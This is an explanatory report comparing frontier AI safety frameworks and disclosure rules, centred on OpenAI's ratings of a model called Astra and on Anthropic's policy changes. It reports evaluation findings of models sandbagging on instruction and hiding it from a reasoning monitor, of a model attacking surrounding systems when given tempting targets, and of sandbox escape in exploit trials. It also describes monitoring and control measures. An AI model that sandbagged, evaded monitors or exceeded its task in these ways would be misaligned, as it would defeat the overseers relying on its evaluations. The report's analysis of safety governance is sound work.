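Astra also passed the fourth test, which asks models to fix real errors in protocols written by experts. Its result on the tacit-knowledge test depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly (63.33%), but counting 16 refusals or partial answers as successes raises the total to 54 (90%). This adjustment gives an upper bound on what the model knows and serves the same purpose as testing a version that does not refuse.

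OpenAI concluded that it should treat Astra as High in biology as a precaution, but said laboratory studies might change that conclusion. Two of the three tests Astra passed may also have become too easy to be useful. Astra did not reach the Critical threshold on any of the four further tests for that level, which cover skills such as predicting how changes to a virus affect its entry into cells.

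Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the SAG. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve outside experts or laboratory trials. The final judgement is "holistic", so a test score alone does not determine the rating.

If the model needs safeguards, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists each way the harm could happen with the measures meant to prevent it, gives evidence on how well those measures work, and estimates the remaining risk. The SAG can then recommend deployment, request more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes.

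The SAG only advises; OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and appoints the SAG's members and chair. Under the framework, leadership can explicitly decide without the SAG, which has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it. In its November post, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, while the framework requires the SAG to review the reports for every deployment in scope. The post covers research and internal use as well as release, so its looser wording doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI has relaxed the rule for releases.

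### Which reports the public sees

The two reports that drive the decision are internal. The public gets an account of the findings, usually in a system card.

| Document | Contents | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Report | Test results and observations that affect their interpretation | SAG and leadership |
| Safeguards Report | Routes to harm, safeguards, evidence that they work, remaining risk | SAG and leadership |
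| SAG record | Reports received, decision and reasoning | Internal; employees can request a summary of the results and recommendation, with limits for sensitive information |
| Published findings | Scope of testing, evaluations in each Tracked Category, reasons for deployment; safeguards if the model is above High | The public |

OpenAI firmly commits that it "will release information" about its results for "major deployments", but the framework does not define that term or set a deadline. OpenAI may also redact or summarize the findings where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety. It could therefore comply without publishing either internal report, and a reader of the system card cannot tell what OpenAI left out.

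### The Astra determination

OpenAI disclosed its assessment of Astra in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Rating and decision | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | "[C]annot rule out" Critical in cybersecurity; pauses Astra work that falls short of stricter security requirements | A short post with the threshold and the steps taken, but no test scores |
| 18 August | Assessment continues; largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold | A description of the pauses, security changes and monitoring |
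| 1 September | Critical in cybersecurity; safeguards judged sufficient for release | Selected capability and safeguard results |
| 3 September | Release begins with a limited set of organizations | System card and a shorter safety overview |

OpenAI issued the first notice quickly, saying in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its conclusion the night before. The framework has no "cannot rule out" level, but it requires additional safeguards during development once OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical.

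Not all of the slowdown resulted from that finding. OpenAI says a two-week pause in some frontier training came after the Hugging Face incident. After the 7 August assessment, it extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It estimates that the monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored.

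The evidence published on 1 September included Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. In that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer and combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

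This is strong evidence that Astra can produce zero-day exploits. But the threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI described only a few. Outsiders have to trust OpenAI's judgement that the results extend to many such systems.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, so the case for release also rests on classifiers, monitoring and restricted access. In another test, OpenAI planted tempting targets around very hard tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its work. Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra never did.

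Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model first to organizations in its Daybreak Access program, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow within days. Only a small group of testers had access to the strongest cyber functions. OpenAI acknowledged that this restriction would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

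The system card added the other two ratings, High in biology and below High in self-improvement. OpenAI revised the card several times in September. On 9 September it added a caution that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

It is unclear whether OpenAI followed its rule on halting development. It said in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it published no new version before rating Astra. OpenAI could answer that the security requirements it introduced in August were the missing Critical standard, since the framework does not require the standard to be public. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, after putting those requirements in place and four days before announcing the rating. Smaller-scale work continued earlier in August, but Critical was then only a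 possibility, and the rule applies once a model reaches the threshold. This reading is defensible, but the public has no published Critical standard to judge the safeguards against.

OpenAI has since applied the level to a second product. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported on 5 November that OpenAI had given the rating to GPT-6 Cyber, which helps security researchers find software flaws and test how attackers could use them. Only selected customers had access at first.

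### Precautionary High ratings

OpenAI rated Astra Critical because it had evidence that the model met the definition. It has applied the High rating more readily. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks with a browser and other tools, as High in biology. In February 2026 it treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, whose release later drew a complaint under SB 53, as High in cybersecurity. In both cases OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that the model met the threshold but chose to apply the safeguards anyway.

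By the time of the second rating, OpenAI had made it company policy to plan as though its new models could pose "High" risk (Coulton, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*, December 2025).

A precautionary High rating disrupts OpenAI's work relatively little because the company already knows which safeguards to apply and can go ahead with the release. With Astra, a similar doubt about the Critical threshold led OpenAI to pause work while it designed stricter controls. Readers can learn from a High rating which safeguards apply, but because the rating may be precautionary, they have to look at the evidence to find out whether OpenAI thinks the model actually has the dangerous ability.

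### Ratings by the company itself

The Dukakis Institute, a think tank, credits OpenAI with disclosing an unusual amount about Astra, including facts against the company's own interest. But it objects that OpenAI defines the Critical level, controls the scale and makes the assessment, so nobody outside the company can tell how the rating compares with any other developer's.

The Astra case is some evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI will rate its models too low, since the rating led to delays and extra costs. OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards were sufficient is harder to accept on trust, because it allowed the release to go ahead.

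OpenAI responds partly by involving outside testers. Its framework provides for third-party evaluation "when available and feasible", if OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants it. For Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute tested abilities that might help the model evade monitoring. It found that Astra obeyed a constraint on what its written reasoning could contain in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. But according to the system card, the institute had limited time, could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and made no claim about whether monitoring works overall.

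OpenAI's leaders have also proposed thresholds that several companies would share. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of 1 December, says that chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass one of these thresholds. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves enforcement unresolved, so for now it does little to answer the institute's objection.

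### Loose rules for evaluations

The framework does not specify which tests OpenAI must run, what scores count as passing, or how strong the evidence for a safeguard must be. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman (2025) called version 2 clearly better than its predecessor but underspecified. He thought the document was not much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards give little detail about the level of assurance required. He also worried about the thresholds, especially the one for cybersecurity. A model below High in cybersecurity does not trigger the framework's specific safeguards against misalignment during internal use.

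OpenAI argues that it needs flexibility because it releases models often and its tests must keep up, with deep dives to check the automated results. The Astra evaluations partly support this argument. OpenAI retired two of its three older tests for Critical biological capability and added three it considered more informative, which a fixed list of tests would have made harder. But OpenAI could change its tests as often as it liked and still state how much remaining risk it would accept.

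Sandbagging is a more basic problem for a system that relies on evaluations. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Astra was following instructions in these tests, so the results are not evidence that it sandbagged its real evaluations, but OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. The framework's answer is to find a testing method that overcomes the problem or to use a conservative upper bound, but it does not explain how to calculate one.

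OpenAI has since introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also says it requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. These changes address Stein-Perlman's complaint about assurance more directly than anything in version 2.

### The removal of persuasion

The first version of the framework tracked persuasion. Its Critical level described content "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief that goes against their interests. OpenAI removed the category in Version 2, arguing that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need a society-wide response. The company now relies on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations.

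Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has a role in dealing with weaker forms of persuasion, but he rejects that argument for the higher levels because a society could hardly defend itself against a system that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything. He thinks a preparedness policy exists to track such risks long before they arrive.

OpenAI's alternatives mostly deal with misuse of its current products. They do not replace a threshold that would trigger new safeguards if a future model became far more persuasive. Because persuasion was removed, the framework also does not require OpenAI to publish findings about it, although the company's separate Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 covers harmful manipulation.

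### Adjusting safeguards to a rival's release

OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. In *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, AiNews read this clause as a sign of competitive pressure. OpenAI's marginal risk argument is that strict safeguards on its own model prevent less harm if attackers can already use an unprotected rival model.

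Besides the public acknowledgement and risk assessment described earlier, OpenAI sets two conditions for loosening its safeguards in response to a rival. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and it must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. OpenAI therefore cannot match the least careful developer, but it can move a long way towards that developer's standard. If other companies adopted the same clause, one careless release could lead to weaker safeguards across the industry.

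Under a less noticed provision, a rival's release can also influence an ordinary deployment decision, without those conditions and without OpenAI announcing any adjustment. When the SAG decides whether safeguards are sufficient, one factor is the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds.

OpenAI did not invoke the adjustment clause in its August and September posts on Astra. It has since cited its pauses in training as an example of a costly safety decision made without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. According to InfoCom, the company argues that common standards would let developers keep building more capable models without putting more cautious developers at a disadvantage.

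## How Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI set thresholds and report

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI test their models for a few dangerous abilities and choose safeguards based on the results, much as OpenAI does. Anthropic has gone furthest in reporting, committing to a public risk report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a model in that time. But in February 2026 it withdrew its promise to stop development unilaterally if its safeguards fell short.

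### What changed in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures in place to keep the risks acceptable. The policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of security and deployment controls that became stricter as models became more capable.

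Anthropic rewrote its whole Responsible Scaling Policy in Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks every frontier developer should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, lists Anthropic's own commitments and its industry-wide recommendations for each of four thresholds. Anthropic's system cards shorten the names of the two weapons thresholds to CB-1 and CB-2.

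| Threshold | What the AI system could do | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous requests |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | Replace the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response |
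| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Describe the models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports |
| Automated R&D | Fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams | Security research, logging of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, stronger red-teaming and externally reviewed Risk Reports |

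The industry-wide recommendations are more demanding. At the automated R&D threshold, Anthropic thinks a developer should have a strong argument that neither a team backed by a leading state nor the developer's own staff, up to the chief executive, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require security close to SL4, the second-highest of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Its own plan commits it to researching such security, but not to having it in place when a model crosses the threshold.

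Anthropic used to specify the controls for future levels in advance. It found this too rigid, so it now sets out what a developer should be able to argue about the remaining risk. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and says third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer judge the company's own arguments.

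### Known and novel weapons

CB-1 concerns people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree who want to produce a known type of weapon. CB-2 concerns a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs that wants to develop a new weapon with effects at least comparable to COVID-19's. The team would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and a model reaches CB-2 if it can do that specialist's job. Anthropic measures this against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, whereas OpenAI's baseline is the tools of 2021.

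Anthropic rewrote the CB-2 definition in version 3.3 (May 2026). In *Claude Opus 4.8: The System Card*, Mowshowitz objects that the earlier wording covered significant help to threat actors in general, while the new wording covers only the replacement of scarce experts. He considers this a weakening of the policy and complains that Anthropic called it a clarification in the system card. In its log, Anthropic describes the change as a revision meant to "better track the threat model of concern". Mowshowitz is right that the new test is narrower. For example, a model that halves the time a team needs for every stage of a project, but cannot replace its leading specialist, gives significant help without reaching CB-2.

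Anthropic applied these thresholds to Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026. According to the system card, the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and Anthropic had not seen a sustained doubling in the pace of its research. The model therefore needed the ASL-3 protections, but not their extension to novel weapons or the measures for automated R&D. Anthropic changed its position on the research threshold within two months.

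### When AI research counts as accelerating

Anthropic currently applies the automated R&D threshold only to AI research, where it thinks its models are probably strongest. There are two ways to reach it. Models could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or the company could observe or expect a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, meaning that

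- capabilities improve at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without them; and
- automation is plausibly a substantial cause, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both their compute and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, so a year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute. At double the rate, a year's progress would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). By the same arithmetic, 1.5 times the normal rate gives a 27-fold increase. Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because twice the work does not always produce twice the progress.

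Anthropic has revised this definition twice since version 3.0. In April it specified that the definition refers to the progress of AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. In July it added that AI must speed progress up. The threshold is not met if AI tools only keep the pace of progress steady when it would otherwise have fallen by half. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might well continue without accelerating.

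Estimates of the acceleration rose quickly in autumn 2026. The Opus 5.5 card put it at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and a later system card at about 1.7. Over the same period, METR investigated Anthropic's research for 11 weeks with access to internal data, and it published the result on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

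The interval includes the twofold threshold, so the estimate alone can't show whether Anthropic had crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also dated 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models had been low as of 15 July, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

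In an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, which Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* dates to 2 November, Anthropic warned that it might soon meet the threshold. On 10 November it told the US securities regulator that it had done so, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". As Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic had stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, that this model had probably not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the definition covers acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it has observed.

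### Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap

A Risk Report, unlike a system card, covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models, as well as any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated R&D than those in an earlier report. For each threat, Anthropic must give its evidence, describe its safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and discuss whether it has crossed a threshold. It must also explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks.

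Anthropic's report can describe the company's position as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic releases a model between reports that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model, which can be part of a system card.

The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its overall conclusion into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. It then lists ways these claims could be wrong, such as a sudden change in capabilities as models grow. Readers who doubt the conclusion can therefore identify which claim they reject. The chapter also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is not independent evidence about whether Claude is misaligned.

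Anthropic may argue that it should proceed even though AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, because its models add little to the risk that rival systems already pose. It must then also compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument is important to the decision, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve the report only with the explicit approval of the board and of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body created to keep Anthropic to its public mission.

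Each Risk Report must also cover any missed goals from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned improvements in security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes these goals as ambitious but achievable, and says they are not hard commitments. Anthropic can change them, but promises to try not to lower a goal simply because it cannot reach it.

One of Anthropic's goals was to find weaknesses in its own safeguards better than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system for this and compared it with bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. It declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal was specific enough to test, although Anthropic judged the result itself.

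### When Anthropic needs an outside reviewer

Anthropic promises a full external review of a Risk Report when two conditions are both met:

- The report covers a "highly capable" model, which is one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the automated R&D threshold.
- The public version leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions.

The Trust can also request a review. It must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They receive an almost unredacted report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

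November's determination has made it less clear when a review is required. Anthropic said that it had met the threshold as a company because of the progress it expects, but the first condition depends on whether a particular model has crossed it. Anthropic could therefore argue that no model in its next report, due by February 2027, is highly capable. In the policy's summary of its plans, Anthropic promises an external review once the threshold is met and doesn't mention redactions. But according to a footnote, the summary adds no commitments to those elsewhere in the policy.

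METR's review of the August report went beyond this minimum, since Anthropic had not yet concluded that it had met the threshold. METR could disagree publicly, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from what METR published. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the company had "redacted a lot" from METR's work and made it harder for others to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. The second is a plausible safety reason for secrecy, but those causes are the evidence the public most needs to judge how long the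 acceleration will last.

### The removed pause commitment

Anthropic says it withdrew its pause commitment because of a collective action problem. It argues that overall risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful company would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the staff member who led the rewrite adds that some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast".

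Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, replies that people had relied on the old promises and that Anthropic broke them. He credits the company for announcing the change before it had to act on it, but thinks the change will make future agreements harder, both between laboratories and with governments. Anthropic's own explanation partly supports him. The company writes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while less careful rivals continue, "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before anyone had seen the consequences of keeping it.

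*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* is an assessment by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. GovAI would rather have a company be honest about its constraints than keep commitments it will not follow. It says that whether the change is an improvement depends on how Anthropic carries it out and whether other companies respond by weakening their own policies.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework commits the company to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition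 heats up* described the new rule more simply, reporting that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one.

Outside those two situations, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. Its commitments therefore don't cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. The old promise was most valuable in that situation, but Anthropic thinks that is also where a unilateral pause would do the least good.

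On 30 November 2026, Anthropic still suspended the general release of new frontier models and moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using newly trained models for research on future ones. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once the company's closest ally.

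Chief executive Dario Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. In the same essay, he said US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. With a gap that small, Anthropic could hardly have shown the clear lead that would have obliged it to wait.

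The pause suggests that Anthropic may still accept a costly delay on its own. It does not restore the old commitment, because Anthropic chose the terms and can end the pause when it likes. Amodei also called for rules that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Such rules would resemble Anthropic's former promise but bind every developer, which would address the company's objection to pausing alone.

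### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published on 17 April, defines these as levels at which a frontier model could pose a severe risk without additional mitigations. In September 2025, the company added a level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations (Google DeepMind, 2025). OpenAI had removed a similar risk from its own framework five months earlier.

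Google DeepMind runs early-warning evaluations, which are meant to alert the company to dangerous abilities before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level (CCL), while there is still time to prepare mitigations. Version 3.1 of its framework adds an earlier tier in some domains, called Tracked Capability Levels, at which the company begins to manage a risk that is not yet critical. The framework has no equivalent of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which are published on a fixed schedule.

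A Google DeepMind model that reaches a critical capability level (CCL) needs a safety case showing that mitigations have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must approve the safety case before the company can deploy the model broadly, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its CCLs for advanced AI research.

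The framework's provision for telling governments is narrower. In version 2.0 (February 2025), Google DeepMind said it would "aim to" share information with the appropriate authorities if a model reached a CCL and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. A model that reached a CCL but had adequate mitigations would not meet that condition, so a government might not know it existed.

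*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis in the Frontier Risk newsletter, considers the April update an improvement, mainly because of the new Tracked Capability Levels and a higher security standard. But it finds the new governance section thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgement. Google DeepMind's summary in *Frontier Safety* says the company involves external parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves most of that decision to Google.

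### Meta and xAI

Meta announced a new framework on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta assesses each model before launch, first without safeguards and then with them, and publishes the findings. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* presents the evidence behind Meta's decision to launch Muse Spark. In July, the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) said that the successor had reached the "high risk" threshold before mitigation, though not for loss of control. Meta released it after concluding that safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower" in every domain. Meta reports this remaining risk as a category rather than a benchmark score.

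xAI, the developer of Grok, is unusual in having set numerical limits. Under its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, it would deploy a system only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries about biological and chemical weapons. For loss of control, the model had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. Outsiders can check such limits more easily than a holistic judgement, but the second one is a weak guide to the danger. A model that lied in 49% of cases would pass, and MASK does not test whether a model could evade monitoring or resist shutdown. xAI said that it "may" publish information about its compliance, which is not a commitment to publish anything.

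### The four frameworks compared

In the table, the entries on Google's disclosures to governments and on xAI refer to their 2025 versions.

| Company | What makes a report due | Public or internal | Outside review | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The calendar, every three to six months; also a significantly more capable model | Public with redactions; at least 200 employees see the full text | Required for heavily redacted reports on models above the automated R&D threshold | Firm on publishing reports; Roadmap goals are not binding |
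| Google DeepMind | A capability: reaching a CCL requires a safety case before broad deployment | Safety case approved internally | "Where required or appropriate" | Firm on approval; "aim to" on telling governments |
| Meta | A release | Public evaluation report | Meta's own teams wrote the Muse Spark 1.1 report | Release depends on "moderate or lower" remaining risk |
| xAI | A deployment | Framework public; results at xAI's discretion | At xAI's discretion | Numerical limits; "may" publish |

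Anthropic's reporting calendar has an advantage over a rule tied to releases, because the company cannot postpone a report by postponing a launch. The drawback is that reports can lag behind the company's newest models. METR's November review covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and the company had since finished training two more powerful internal models. A capability trigger could produce a report sooner, but only if the developer tests at the right time and is willing to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI's framework, which combines releases and capabilities, depends on the company's own judgement in the same way.

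### Independent ratings

The simplest way to compare the frameworks is to record which elements each contains. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* does this for 12 company policies.

| Element | Policies that include it | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability measures | 12 of 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Policy on updates | 12 of 12 | Yes | Yes |
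| How often to evaluate models | 9 of 12 | Yes | No |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | Yes | No |
| Efforts to draw out a model's full capabilities in tests | 7 of 12 | Yes | No |

SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores how well the frameworks manage risk, from identifying dangers to governing the company's response. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and rated none of them better than "weak".

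The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader than SaferAI's ratings. A panel of independent experts grades companies on their overall conduct, including research and governance, and safety frameworks are one of the six areas graded. In the winter 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. The difference in scope may explain why Google DeepMind did clearly better than Meta on the Index but slightly worse in SaferAI's ratings.

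Both sets of scores predate Anthropic's version 3.0 and the 2026 frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta, so they are a poor guide to how the companies now rank. METR's count may still hold for Anthropic, because version 3.4 also contains conditions for halting development. Those conditions now apply in far fewer situations, but a count of elements does not measure that change.

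## What must be reported when a model is released

A developer that releases a frontier model in both California and the EU has to prepare two different documents. In California it must publish a transparency report, which can be short, on its website. Under the EU's Code of Practice it sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Model Report contains detailed evidence about the model's risks, but the public may see only a summary of it or nothing at all.

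### California's transparency report

The transparency report is due before a developer deploys a new frontier model, or at the same moment. The developer doesn't have to send it to a state agency or wait for approval. The California Legislature lists seven items that every frontier developer must include, whatever its revenue:

- the address of the developer's website
- a way for a person to contact the developer
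- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

None of the seven concerns danger. A developer could cover them on one page, mostly with sentences from its product announcement.

Large frontier developers must also summarize:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that they carried out under their own frontier AI framework
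- the results of those assessments
- how far third-party evaluators were involved
- any other steps they took to follow the framework for this model

SB 53 limits catastrophic risk to incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, commits a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human supervision, or escapes the control of its developer or user. A developer that found its model unusually good at manipulating voters would not have to report it. The summaries describe assessments made under the developer's own framework, so a developer that plans few tests has little to summarize.

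The report also doesn't have to explain why the developer thought the model was safe enough to release. A developer could state accurately that its model gave substantial help with a weapons task, list its safeguards and stop there.

A developer complies if it puts the required information in a system card. The law does not require a separate heading for this information, so readers may have to search for it in a document of several hundred pages. The Legislature encourages, but does not require, developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices.

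### The EU Model Report

The AI Act sets only general duties for models with systemic risk. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, the Code of Practice defines processes and measures for carrying out those duties. The Model Report is one of these. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose drafting was chaired by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, specifies the contents of the Model Report in far more detail than SB 53 does for the transparency report.

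| Item | California transparency report, large developer | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Release date, languages, kinds of output | Architecture, capabilities, training method and data, and how these differ from the provider's other models |
| Intended behaviour | Intended uses and general restrictions | Principles the model should follow, topics it should refuse, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation) |
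| Risk assessment | Summary of assessments and results | All test results relevant to systemic risk, how the tests were run and scored, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation |
| Safeguards | Summary of other steps taken under the framework | All safety and security measures, and the limitations of the safety measures |
| Reasons for release | Not required | Detailed justification for accepting the risks, with safety margins |
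| Outside evaluators | Extent of their involvement | Their available reports and the reasons for choosing them, or a justification for having none |
| Future development | Not required | Plans for developing the model over the next six months |
| Recipient | The public | The AI Office |

The random samples let the AI Office check a developer's interpretation of its own tests. If a developer reports that its model failed 90% of tasks in a cyberattack test, the samples may show whether the model lacked the skill, refused to help or ran into a software fault. The AI Office can ask for more samples if five are too few to tell.

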